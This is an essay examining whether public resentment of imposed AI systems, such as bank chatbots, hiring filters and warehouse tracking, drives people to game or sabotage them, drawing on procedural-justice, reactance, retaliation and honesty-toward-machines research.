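# Public resentment of imposed AI deployments as a driver of adversarial use

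## What an imposed AI deployment is, and what counts as adversarial use

An imposed AI deployment is an AI system that someone else has decided people must deal with, and that they have no practical way to refuse or influence. For example, a bank may put a chatbot in front of its help desk, an employer may use software to sort job applications, and a warehouse may score its staff using data from their scanners. Such arrangements are now common. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, in which 31% of employed adults said that their job requires AI.

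Some people try to trick, evade or damage the AI systems they encounter. Many clearly stand to gain from it, for example by getting a job interview or a longer break. But some may also do it because they resent the organisation that forced the system on them. If so, the way an organisation introduces a system affects how much people attack it later. "Forced" and "attack" are both loose words, so it would be easy to make this claim true or false by definition.

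### No exit, no voice, no notice

Imposition has three features, and a deployment can have any of them without the others. People have no exit if they cannot get the service or keep the job without dealing with the system. They have no voice if they had no say in whether and how the organisation uses it, and have no effective way to contest what it does. They have no notice if nobody told them about it.

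People's ability to opt out of an AI system is mostly a matter of degree. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a philosophical paper on automated decisions, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) describe three ways people can lose that ability. The only provider may use the system, as when a court applies a risk-assessment tool to a defendant. Every provider in a sector may use one. Or an alternative may exist but be out of practical reach, such as a school without algorithmic admissions at the other end of the region. They add that poor and marginalised people have fewer reasonable alternatives, so the same system can be optional for one person and imposed on another.

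A telephone company can tell customers that they are using a chatbot and still give them no way to reach a human. Many people seem to mind this. When the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human agent. The reverse case is a secret AI filter on an optional application, such as one for a prize. Applicants can choose not to apply, but they don't know that AI is screening the forms.

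People can know all about a system and still have no voice in it. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exam regulator, used an algorithm to help set pupils' grades in place of exams. Ofqual had consulted organisations, but this did not give the pupils a voice. *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?* (Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols, 2024) reports that Ofqual defended itself by pointing to its meetings with stakeholders, while students complained that they had no chance to show individually what they could do.

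Lack of notice differs from lack of exit or voice because people cannot resent a system until they know or suspect that it exists. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and found that some had learned of the labour tracking from colleagues, or by wondering how a manager knew their package count. Finding out gave them notice but no more exit or voice. Disclosure may even increase attacks for a while, because people who know about a filter can target it.

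### Perceived legitimacy and its neighbours

Imposition is a feature of the deployment, while perceived legitimacy is the belief of those affected that an organisation has the right to use this system on them in this way. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses a similar concept from political sociology and stresses that legitimacy is a judgement made by the audience, not a property of the technology. Several other attitudes are hard to distinguish from perceived legitimacy in a survey.

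Trust is the expectation that a system or its operator will behave reliably and in good faith. Someone can trust an AI system and still think an organisation has no right to leave them without an alternative. According to Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It*, more than 70% of Americans want a right to deal with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings, and both regular users and novices supported the proposal.

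Disliking a decision is also different from seeing it as illegitimate. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, showed participants policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other people's experiences of the issue through an interactive display rated the decisions as more legitimate. Disliking an imposed chatbot also doesn't mean disliking AI in general. The customers in Gartner's survey had used outside tools such as ChatGPT about three times as often as the company's own bot in their latest service problem.

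Expected accuracy is probably the easiest to confuse with legitimacy, since engineers can measure and improve it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends impulsively. You might have good intentions, an excellent record and the ability to manage your friend's money far better than they do, but you still wouldn't be entitled to take it over. By the same reasoning, a hiring filter could be more accurate than every human recruiter, and applicants could still question who authorized its use.

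People's beliefs about legitimacy can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen and Enron were seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out, so perceived legitimacy doesn't prove moral or legal legitimacy. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a lawful, well-run system. Their belief is what matters for predicting their behaviour, but it doesn't establish who is right.

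Resentment is anger at being wronged, directed at whoever the angry person holds responsible. Many people judge a system illegitimate without becoming angry about it. General anger about AI is a poor measure of this resentment. The Rutgers survey found that the share of Americans who describe themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but they might just as easily be angry about jobs or electricity bills as about any system they have encountered.

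### The range of responses

Adversarial use means deliberately making a system fail at what its operator wants it to do. Much of what people do about unwelcome AI does not meet this definition.

The mildest response is avoidance. In a later release, Gartner (2026) reported that 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Some people avoid AI on principle. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes a job seeker who had given up AI tools in the hope that employers would stop screening with AI too. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), artists abstained from generative AI as a form of resistance, though employers and clients forced some of them to use it.

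A person using a workaround reaches the goal by another route, for example by visiting the branch instead of arguing with the bot. A workaround is adversarial only if it depends on a failure that the person causes on purpose.

Gaming is adversarial use for personal gain that leaves the system running. Some of the Amazon workers, for example, logged out of the tracking system and back in to get an easier task. Cheon and Erickson observe that most such tricks helped keep productivity rates high, as management wanted. Deceiving the software in this way counts as gaming, but it is weak evidence of revolt because the workers still accepted the goal of high productivity.

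Sabotage is intended to damage the system, its data or its reputation, whether or not the saboteur gains anything. Verbal abuse is a borderline case because insulting a chatbot usually doesn't affect how it works. It counts as adversarial use only when the person means it to disrupt something.

Open protest includes complaints, lawsuits, strikes and campaigns. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) separates it from covert resistance because protesters make explicit demands of identifiable people, while someone who evades a system makes no demands. The distinction is also useful here because protest, though it can end a system's use more thoroughly than any trick, works by changing the operator's decision and doesn't make the system malfunction.

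Refusing to use a system or complaining about it therefore does not count as adversarial use. A system has not failed at its task when someone declines to use it, and a complaint gives the operator information that an honest operator should want. The narrow definition also has a practical purpose, because people who dislike a system can be expected to avoid it and complain about it. If those responses counted as attacks, resentment would be linked to attacks almost by definition.

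### Hard cases

A caller who swears at a voice bot may be angry, or may be faking anger because it triggers a transfer to a human. Only the caller who fakes it is gaming the system, but a listener might not be able to tell the difference from a recording. At Taco Bell drive-throughs, staff listen in on the AI that takes orders, and McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) mentions customers who raised their voices at the bot and were surprised when a worker broke in. Those customers were simply angry, and the handover worked as intended.

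An applicant who hides keywords in a CV to score higher with a screening program is gaming it, whether or not they have a grievance. Applicants could do this just to get a job, so the act alone is almost no evidence of resentment.

A worker who feeds the company's AI tool false data so that it produces rubbish is sabotaging it. Skipping the company's AI training is only refusal, because the tool still works as it did before, though some surveys count this as sabotage too.

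Adversarial use includes pranks by people with no grievance. In 2025 a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, includes reports that describe the customer as a troll and the order as a viral prank. IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* presents the same order as a way to get past the machine and speak to an employee. The order is adversarial use on either reading, because the definition concerns what a person does to the system. Anyone studying motive has to establish it separately.

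### The argument

The claim that resentment of imposed systems drives attacks on them can now be set out in steps.

1. Imposing an AI deployment lowers its perceived legitimacy among the people subject to it.
2. Lower perceived legitimacy raises the attempt rate or the effort per attempt, beyond what personal gain explains.
3. This happens in real deployments, not only in laboratories.
4. Common safety assumptions treat users' hostility as fixed.

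Conclusion: how an organisation deploys a system partly determines how much attack the system faces.

The attempt rate is the share of the people meeting a system who try to subvert it at all. Effort per attempt is the time, skill and persistence that someone who tries puts in. If one counts effort in minutes, the total attack is roughly

people meeting the system × attempt rate × effort per attempt.

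Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people call a help line in a week, 2% of them try to make the bot fail, and each spends five minutes trying. That adds up to 1,000 minutes of attack. Doubling either the number of people trying or the time each spends would double the total, but the two increases create different problems for the operator. A simple filter may stop half-hearted attempts, however many there are, while one persistent person may find a flaw the filter misses and post it online for others to use.

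The ideal study for premise 1 would vary exit, voice and notice one at a time, hold the system's accuracy and outcome constant, and ask the people subject to the system whether the organisation has the right to use it. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) comes fairly close for voice and notice. In its nine surveys, respondents read short descriptions of decisions by companies and rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100. In the survey that varied only the type of decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered the rating by about 44 points. In another, which varied the type of decision and the safeguards, ratings were only about 4.5 points higher with a right of appeal than with notice alone. Notice did not generally raise legitimacy, though an appeal could help after a bad outcome. Outcomes can therefore far outweigh procedure,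 and a study that lets both vary will mislead. The respondents were also judging other people's cases, and the surveys did not test exit because no description varied whether the person could go elsewhere.

Oomen and colleagues studied real reactions in 184,637 social media posts and comments about seven AI deployments. The tone was more negative where nobody had asked for consent, but only by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The seven cases ranged from a quiz show to a fatal car crash, so they differed in much more than consent. The tone of a post is also at best a rough sign of how legitimate people think a deployment is.

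The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Testing it requires experiments that randomly assign people to an imposed or a chosen system, give both groups the same reward for cheating, and record who tries and how hard. A condition in which cheating earns nothing, or leaves the cheater worse off, would be especially informative. Pi and colleagues write that communities turn to more adversarial means when consultation fails or is unavailable, which restates the premise. But they state it as background, and their 43 cases consist of open demands, so the cases cannot show whether covert attacks increase.

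Random assignment also matters because offering a choice changes who uses the bot. Suppose ten of 100 callers would attack any bot they disliked. If the company offers a human alternative, perhaps eight of the ten take it, leaving two attackers among 92 users. Without the alternative, all ten stay, and the attempt rate is 10% instead of about 2%, even though imposition has made nobody more hostile. An operator might not care about the difference, since the attacks are real either way and the conclusion would still hold, but it would hold because of sorting, not resentment.

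Testing premise 3 requires logs from the same system, either from branches where it was compulsory and branches where it was optional, or from before and after a company removed the opt-out. Incident reports are a poor substitute because they don't show how many people used the system. Taco Bell had put its AI in more than 500 drive-throughs, and one famous order for water doesn't show what share of customers tried something similar. Covert acts are also hard to count. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) borrows from social theory the idea of "everyday resistance", which is less visible and more incidental than organised protest, and people who resist in this way have good reason not to report it.

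Premise 4 is a claim about documents and habits, so the way to check it is to read threat models, which are stated assumptions about who will attack a system, why, and with what means. The test is whether the expected number or persistence of attackers changes when the deployment becomes compulsory. A threat model that keeps both fixed is not necessarily mistaken. Ignoring how many ordinary users it has annoyed matters little for a team that already plans for the most determined attacker imaginable, but a team that relies on most users cooperating could be badly wrong.

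## Why being forced may turn people against a system

The argument depends on whether people attack a system more often, or harder, because they think nobody had the right to impose it on them. Long before companies released AI to the public, researchers had developed three explanations of why people might do this. Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice concerns why people obey authorities, Jack Brehm's theory of reactance concerns how people respond to losing a choice, and research on retaliation concerns how employees get back at employers who treat them unfairly. The explanations differ on who will resist, whom they will target and what would calm them, so in principle evidence could distinguish between the explanations.

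To compare them, take a bank that closes its telephone help line and leaves its customers with a chatbot.

### Procedural justice

Most people obey most laws even when the police are very unlikely to catch them. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the American psychologist Tyler, argues that this obedience begins with how authorities treat people. People who deal with a police officer or a court notice whether they get to tell their side of the story, whether officials apply the same rules to everyone, and whether officials are polite and seem to mean well. From this they judge whether the procedure was fair, and that judgement is partly separate from whether they got the result they wanted. If they think it was fair, they are more likely to accept that the authority has a right to make decisions that bind them. They then tend to comply even when nobody is watching, because they think it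 is right.

Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind argued that polite treatment matters, as well as the outcome of a case, because people learn where they stand from how officials treat them. They may judge whether they count as full members of the community by whether an official listens to them or brushes them off.

Tyler's best-known evidence came from telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom took part again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as speeding and shoplifting laws. This was still true after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught.

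In the bank example, Tyler's account predicts resistance from customers who feel that nobody asked or listened to them, including some whose problem the bot solved. They would resist the bank's authority in general. Someone who no longer thinks the bank deserves their honesty might mislead the bot or leave something out of a loan application. The bank could calm these customers by consulting them, explaining its reasons and letting them contest what the bot does, even if it never reopened the telephone line.

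The account better explains why people stop cooperating than why they attack. A customer who no longer feels obliged to be honest with the bank has lost a reason not to trick its bot, but still needs a reason to spend time doing it.

The main objection to Tyler is that much of the evidence is correlational. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that research had linked seeing the police as fair with obeying the law, but had not shown that fair treatment causes the obedience. Someone raised to respect rules may both think well of the police and never shoplift. Causation could also run the other way, since people who break the law tend to have more unpleasant encounters with the police. The same doubt would apply to a survey of the bank's customers. If those who called the chatbot illegitimate also tried to trick it more often,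 the reason might be that some people dislike banks and enjoy tricking bots.

Tyler replied in the same year, defending the causal reading and pointing to support from outside policing. Perhaps a better reply came from David Weisburd and colleagues (2022), who ran a randomised trial at 120 crime hot spots in three American cities. Officers with intensive training in procedural justice patrolled half of the hot spots, and officers without it patrolled the rest. Recorded crime fell by about 14% where the trained officers patrolled, relative to the other hot spots, but residents there did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate. So the trial is good evidence that treating people fairly can change behaviour, but weaker evidence that it does so by making them see the authority as legitimate.

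### Reactance

Brehm, also an American psychologist, published *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* in 1966. According to the theory, people who believe they are free to do something feel an urge to regain that freedom when someone threatens or removes it. The urge is stronger the more they valued the freedom and the more serious the threat is. They can act on it directly, by doing what the rule forbids, or indirectly, by thinking worse of the rule and of whoever made it. Guo (2024), in *Exploring college students’ resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*, notes that direct action is often antisocial or against social norms, so people usually respond indirectly. Brehm also held that some people are generally quicker to react than others.

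In the bank's case, the theory predicts that customers who used to telephone and liked being able to will resist the bot. A customer who joined after the line closed has lost nothing and should react much less. On Tyler's account, that customer could resent the bot just as much if the bank ignored them. The theory also implies that customers who want the telephone line back have a motive to get past the bot, but not to hurt the bank. Reopening the line would calm them even if they rarely used it, while an apology alone would do little.

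Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons, in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), found that people tended to talk themselves into favouring a restriction when it was certain to take effect, and to resist it when there was some chance that it wouldn't. An imposed deployment, which by definition leaves no practical way out, might therefore provoke less reactance than one that people still hope to escape. Resistance might also peak between the announcement and the launch, and fade once people see that the bot will stay.

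Guo applied the theory to software that people must use. Many Chinese universities require students to run on campus with an app that records their runs, and nearly 500 universities use the most popular one. In April 2023, Guo surveyed 449 first- and second-year students at a university in Liaoning that had required this for five years. The students rated their agreement with statements about how far the university threatened their freedom, how angry they were and what they thought of the running.

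The results fit Brehm's theory. Guo reports path coefficients, which estimate how many standard deviations one measure moves when another rises by one, allowing for the other measures in the model. Reactance was higher in students who perceived more threat (0.54) and in those with a stronger general tendency towards it (0.26). Students with more reactance had worse attitudes to the running (−0.63) and less intention to do it as exercise (−0.39). Perceived threat was more strongly associated with giving up other activities (0.46) than with the extra effort (0.20), as one would expect if students minded the loss of choice more than the work.

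But every student in the survey faced the requirement, so we can't tell how much they would have disliked a voluntary app. Guo also measured everything once, in the same questionnaire, and some of the questions overlap. One item for perceived threat asked whether the running threatened students' freedom to choose what they did outside class, and one for reactance asked whether the university ignored their right to choose how to exercise. A student who agrees with one will almost automatically agree with the other, so part of the 0.54 probably comes from the similar wording.

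A more serious limitation is that Guo did not observe what the students did. Guo mentions earlier reports of students gaming the system by hiring others to run for them, but did not ask the students surveyed whether they had done this. Reactance also explained only 15% of the variation in students' intentions, compared with 40% of the variation in their attitudes. Its link to actual cheating could be weaker still, and hiring a substitute saves a student time whether or not they resent the university.

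### Retaliation

Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano, two organisational psychologists, describe how people decide that someone has wronged them by comparing what happened with what might have happened. People ask whether they would have been better off if things had gone differently, whether the person in charge could have acted differently, and whether that person should have. Someone who answers yes to all three has a person to blame, and their anger gives them a motive to retaliate.

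Folger and Daniel Skarlicki tested the link between unfairness and retaliation in *Retaliation in the Workplace* (1997), a study of 240 employees at a manufacturing plant. They asked co-workers about acts such as deliberately damaging equipment or wasting materials, so they didn't have to rely on employees to admit to their own retaliation. Employees who thought their pay was unfair retaliated more, but only if they also thought the company's procedures were unfair and their managers treated them badly. If that pattern is causal, an employer who can't afford higher pay could still prevent much of the retaliation by making procedures fair or by ensuring that managers treat employees well.

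Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) came closer to an experiment. A company temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. At one, an executive explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while at the other, managers announced the cut briefly, with little explanation. A third plant kept its normal pay. Theft rose at both plants with the cut, but considerably more at the one with the brief announcement. Because each condition had only one plant, other differences between the plants could have contributed. Theft also let employees recover lost pay, though that motive was equally strong at both plants with the cut.

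A bank customer has most reason to retaliate if the bot harmed them, for example by failing to stop a fraudulent payment, and if they think the bank closed the telephone line only to save money. They would blame the executive who made that decision, but they can't reach that person. The bot is available all day, so it may become the target if they believe making it fail will cost the bank money or embarrass it. Compensation, an apology or a convincing explanation should calm them, but reopening the telephone line might not, because it doesn't make up for the harm.

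The explanations also predict different kinds of adversarial use. Reactance should mostly lead people to find ways around the bot, and a loss of perceived legitimacy should remove their scruples about gaming it. Only retaliation gives people a reason to do harm even when they lose something by it, so it is the best candidate for explaining sabotage.

### The same rule, voted in or imposed

Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules when they wrote the rules themselves, and tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman cite both findings in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) but, raising a problem similar to Nagin and Telep's, point out that villages that write their own rules may have been more cooperative to begin with. To separate the effect of choosing a rule from differences between the people who choose it, they ran an experiment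 with 276 students at Brown University.

The students played a game in pairs. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. A student who defected while the other cooperated got 60 and left the other with 10. Defecting therefore earned a student more points whatever the other did, and after ten rounds only about 7% of students were still cooperating.

Each student then voted, in a group of four, on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine was 12 points, which cut the defector's reward from 60 to 48. With the fine in place, a student earned more by cooperating if the other student cooperated (50 points against 48), but still earned more by defecting if the other defected (40 against 10). A student who cared only about points should therefore cooperate only if they were at least about 94% sure that the other would too.

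After the vote, a computer randomly decided whether to count it. If not, the computer randomly chose whether to impose the fine. It then told the students what had happened. Because the researchers knew how every student had voted, even when the votes didn't count, they could compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same rule, but differed only in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

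| How the student had voted | Cooperated when the group voted the fine in | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

In the first round after the vote, with the mix of voters held constant, the fine raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points when a group had chosen it and by about 36 when the computer had imposed it. Choosing the rule thus added about 14 points. The comparison rests on fairly few people, since only 17 students had voted against a fine that their group then adopted.

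Imposing the rule made it work less well, but resentment explains the result poorly. Students who had voted against the fine had the most reason to resent it, yet they cooperated equally often whether their group or the computer had chosen it. The whole difference in that round came from students who had voted for the fine, and they seemed more encouraged by the vote than angry at the computer. The computer also chose at random, which left students with nobody to blame, so the experiment hardly tests retaliation.

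A successful vote may encourage people because it reveals that most of the group wants to cooperate. The researchers tested this by telling some groups what the majority had wanted even though the computer had not used their votes, but this did not change the groups' behavior. A vote could still help by making cooperation the obvious choice for everyone at once.

*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) later re-analysed the data with a method that doesn't require knowing how people would have voted under an imposed rule. In groups that adopted the fine, 75% of students had voted for it, compared with 53% of all students whose votes counted. Reweighting those groups to match the overall 53:47 split between supporters and opponents lowered their cooperation rate from 70% to 61%. This was still 13 points higher than the 48% rate in groups where the computer had imposed the fine.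 The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), though less clearly so in the original sessions alone (p = 0.07).

They also ran a new experiment, with a different result. In groups of three, 216 students at the University of York added up two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on the pay scheme, and the computer chose for the others. Students paid per answer got 47.8 sums right if their group had voted for the scheme and 41.0 if the computer had imposed it. Nearly half of this apparent benefit of choice arose because students who were good at sums had voted to be paid per answer. After reweighting to correct for this, the difference shrank to 3.5 answers and was no longer significant (p = 0.21).

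In the York task, no student's work affected anyone else's pay. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei suggest that choosing a rule may matter mainly where people's best action depends on what they expect others to do. A customer alone with a chatbot is more like a student adding up numbers. Customers who share tricks online are closer to the cooperation game, because a trick is more worth trying if others are trying it too. But the York estimate was imprecise, and is also consistent with a benefit of up to about nine extra answers.

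### When another person does the controlling

In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one player, the principal, could impose a rule on another, the agent. The agent received 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who had none. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent gave. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice to them or force them to give a small minimum, such as 5 points.

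With that minimum, agents gave 25.1 points on average when the principal left them free and 12.2 when the principal controlled them. Principals received double what agents gave, so they got about 50 points without control and 24 with it. Principals who ruled out gifts of 0 to 4 points therefore lost about half of their income.

A small minimum can backfire like this because agents differ. Forcing a selfish agent, who would otherwise give nothing, to give 5 points earns the principal 10. But a generous agent who would have given 40, leaving both players with 80, might give only 5 out of annoyance at the minimum. The principal's income from that agent would then fall from 80 to 10, which cancels the gain from seven selfish agents.

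Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about the control. Most of those who reacted negatively described it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. People might want to retaliate for the slight of being distrusted, and losing choice sets off reactance, so the answers support both explanations and can't be used to choose between them.

Other researchers have only partly replicated the result. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums on 476 students. Many agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but this reaction was usually too small to outweigh what the minimum gained from selfish agents. Kessler and Leider's *Finding the Cost of Control* (2013) reviews several such attempts and finds the same pattern in most. In one, Hagemann (2007) found that agents whom the principal left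 free gave more when the instructions described control as the power to "force" them than when the wording was milder. Hagemann concluded that students in the original experiment may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

Kessler and Leider ran their own version with 464 people to find out when control backfires. Before learning who would be the agent, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that the agent would give 40 of their 120 points. In the basic version, the principal could then impose a minimum of 4. Without an agreement, most agents gave very little anyway and the minimum did no harm. With an agreement, agents gave an average of 28.9 points when the principal left them free and 23.7 when the principal imposed the minimum. The share of agents who gave 4 points or fewer rose from 26% to 38%.

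These results suggest that people withdraw goodwill when they feel controlled, and that they can only withdraw goodwill they already had. If so, a bank whose customers have always dealt honestly with it has more to lose from an insulting chatbot than one whose customers already mislead it whenever they can.

In another version, the minimum applied only if both players asked for it, and either of them might turn out to be the agent. Agents gave more when their partner had asked for the minimum (22.2 points) than when the partner had not (19.8). This is some evidence that consent removes the harm, but part of the difference arises because agents who wanted a minimum gave less to partners who hadn't asked for one, perhaps suspecting them of planning to give nothing. When neither player asked, agents gave about 27 points on average.

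Only some of the players reacted this way, also. Everyone took turns as principal, and those who often imposed the minimum on others hardly reacted when it was imposed on them. Those who seldom imposed it gave about 4.5 points less. If people differ in this way about AI systems, imposition would mainly raise the attempt rate by bringing in people who would otherwise have behaved well, and many others would not respond at all.

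Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, tested perceived legitimacy more directly. In their model, agents give because they would feel guilty about disappointing the principal. A principal who imposes a minimum seems to expect little, so the agent feels free to give little. The agent should be less likely to infer low expectations if the control has another obvious justification. Schnedler and Vadovic proposed that a control might be justified because it applies to a group and can stop the selfish members, or because it protects something the principal already owns, as a lock protects against theft. In their experiment, the negative reaction to control was smaller in both cases.

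The reason for a rule can therefore affect how people respond to it, even when the restriction is the same. A bank that puts every customer through an automated fraud check, and can show that the check protects their savings, should meet less resistance than one that singles out a few customers without saying why. But if the guilt model is right, the hidden cost of control need not involve resentment, because an agent who thinks "they only expect 5, so 5 will do" is not retaliating. Schnedler and Vadovic's experiment supports the idea that legitimacy changes behaviour, but does not establish whether anger is involved.

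### When people learn that someone used AI

The experiments above did not involve AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on how trust changes when people or organisations disclose that they used AI in their work. Participants judged, for example, professors, managers, artists and investment funds, and consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not.

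Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use lowers trust because people see the use of AI as less legitimate, and several of the experiments support this explanation. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But it fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, so an organisation that keeps its AI secret to protect its reputation takes a risk.

In these experiments, legitimacy meant roughly whether the conduct seemed proper and acceptable, which is broader than whether an organisation has the right to make people deal with a system they can't refuse. The participants were not subject to any system and had no opportunity to attack one. The experiments therefore suggest that using AI can make an organisation seem somewhat less legitimate even when nobody is forced to deal with it.

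This makes the effect of imposition hard to measure. If a researcher compared an imposed chatbot with a human customers had chosen to speak to, any extra hostility toward the chatbot could come from its being an AI, from the lack of choice, or from both. The researcher would also need to see how people treat a chatbot they have chosen and a human they have to deal with.

### Holding back and attacking

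Many people who would withhold effort in a laboratory game from someone who had insulted them would never attack a deployed system. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, an agent who holds back keeps the points, and holding back takes a moment, breaks no rule and carries no risk. In Kessler and Leider's version, the average drop in effort after an agreement was worth about 26 cents to the agent and cost the principal about 52 cents. A person who wants to make a company's AI fail may have to spend hours finding out how, may risk losing an account or a job, and may gain nothing.

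The effect could also be stronger outside the laboratory than in the games. Players met a stranger once and lost a trivial freedom for a few minutes, whereas software may score a warehouse worker every day for years. The players dealt with another person, and people may feel less guilt about deceiving a machine. People under constant monitoring may also come to feel less responsible for how they behave.

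A game closer to adversarial use would let agents give up some of their own points to destroy the principal's. An agent who did this when the principal had imposed a minimum, but not when both had agreed to it, could hardly be doing it for gain. If destroying points were also slow and tedious, the experimenters could measure how many agents tried it and how long each kept going.

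## People cheat machines more readily even without a grievance

Someone who lies to a bank's chatbot may have nothing against the bank. They may find it easier to lie to a machine than to a person, because they feel less guilty or because nobody is there to think badly of them. This is the strongest rival to the claim that resentment drives adversarial use. If it is right, a company that replaces its staff with software will face more dishonesty even if it consults its customers first and they all welcome the change.

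### Coin tosses reported to people and machines

The clearest evidence comes from *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022), which reports two experiments with 848 people recruited through two universities in Zurich. In the first, 468 people tossed a coin ten times, typically at home, and reported the results. Each successful toss earned two Swiss francs, so someone who lied about every failure could make 20 francs (about $20). Nobody watched the tosses, and the experimenters promised not to ask about the reports, so lying carried no risk of punishment.

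The experimenters randomly decided how each person would report their results. Some called an experimenter on Skype without video, and some typed to an experimenter in a chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that prompted them with recordings of the experimenters' voices.

Nobody could prove that a particular person had lied, but the experimenters could estimate how much each group lied. Honest people report success on about half of their tosses. If people report a share *m* of their failures as successes, their reported success rate is *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1. For example, a group that reports 60% successes has misreported 20% of its failures.

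| How people reported | Tosses reported as successes | Failures they lied about |
|---|---|---|
| To a person, by voice | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| To a person, by text | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| To a machine with a recorded human voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| On an online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

People therefore cheated about three times as much on the form as on the phone to a person. Resentment is a poor explanation for this difference, because the experimenters imposed both ways of reporting, and the pay and the risk were the same for everyone.

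Cohn and colleagues think people lied less to a person because they wanted to look honest, even to a stranger. Reporting eight or more successes out of ten looks suspicious, since only about 5.5% of honest reports would be that high. Among people reporting to a person, 8.4% reported that many, compared with 20.9% of those reporting to a machine. Six or seven successes is easier to believe, and people reported it about equally often to machines and people.

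In the second experiment, 380 new people reported ten tosses on an online form, then chose whether to report ten more on the form or by calling the experimenter. About half chose to call. People who had reported more successes the first time, and so were more likely to have cheated, were also more likely to choose the form, by 3.8 percentage points for each extra success.

This complicates the earlier point that a human alternative draws away callers who would attack any bot they disliked. Callers who want to cheat for money may stay with the bot while honest callers leave. Suppose ten of 100 callers want to cheat, and half of the other 90 switch to a human. The bot is left with ten cheats among 55 callers, so its attempt rate rises from 10% to 18% although nobody has become less honest. Offering a choice could therefore raise or lower the attempt rate on a bot, depending on whether most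 of its attackers are motivated by anger or by money.

The experiments predate modern chatbots, and the automated system could do little more than play recordings. The money also came from a research budget, which some people may feel freer to cheat than a neighbour or a small shop. But these limitations affect how much people cheat machines more than how that compares with cheating a person.

### Guilt and the feeling of being judged

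Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) found similar results for customers in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*. Across four studies, people were more inclined to behave unethically towards AI and robots than towards human staff. The researchers attribute this to people expecting to feel less guilty. They tested and ruled out the explanation that people thought a machine was less likely to catch them. Lower guilt also seems to explain why shoppers are less willing to report a mistake at a self-checkout or an AI checkout than to a human cashier.

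People might feel less guilty about cheating a machine because they don't think it can judge them. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) tested this by asking 128 people to imagine that an online shop's customer service had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 if a chatbot had made the mistake and 4.74 if an employee had (p = 0.048). Those who imagined the chatbot worried less about making a bad impression, and this statistically accounted for the difference, whereas a sense of being entitled to the money did not.

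In one story, however, the employee replied personally and apologised for the inconvenience, while in the other the chatbot followed its "automated protocol" and did not apologise. Some people may have been more honest with the employee because of the apology. This matters here because an apology should also calm someone with a grievance.

The effect is not very robust either. In a later experiment by Espartel and colleagues, 196 people chose between keeping the £200 and reporting the mistake, and it made no significant difference whether a chatbot or a person had made the mistake (p = 0.43). Half of the participants had first written about a time when they worried that someone was judging them. This did not make them feel more judged by the chatbot, which suggests that reminding customers to be honest may not replace a human audience.

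In a pilot study by Espartel and colleagues, 94 participants read about a traveller called Sam who had lost luggage worth £500 and could claim up to £1,500 from the airline without proof. They guessed that Sam would claim £807 on average if an AI handled the claim and £726 if an employee did. This difference could reflect grievance rather than low guilt, since Espartel and colleagues point out that people might have had retaliation in mind because the airline had already let Sam down. They therefore dropped the lost luggage from their later experiments. People still stated stronger intentions to keep the shop's money when a chatbot had made the mistake, though the difference in the last experiment was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

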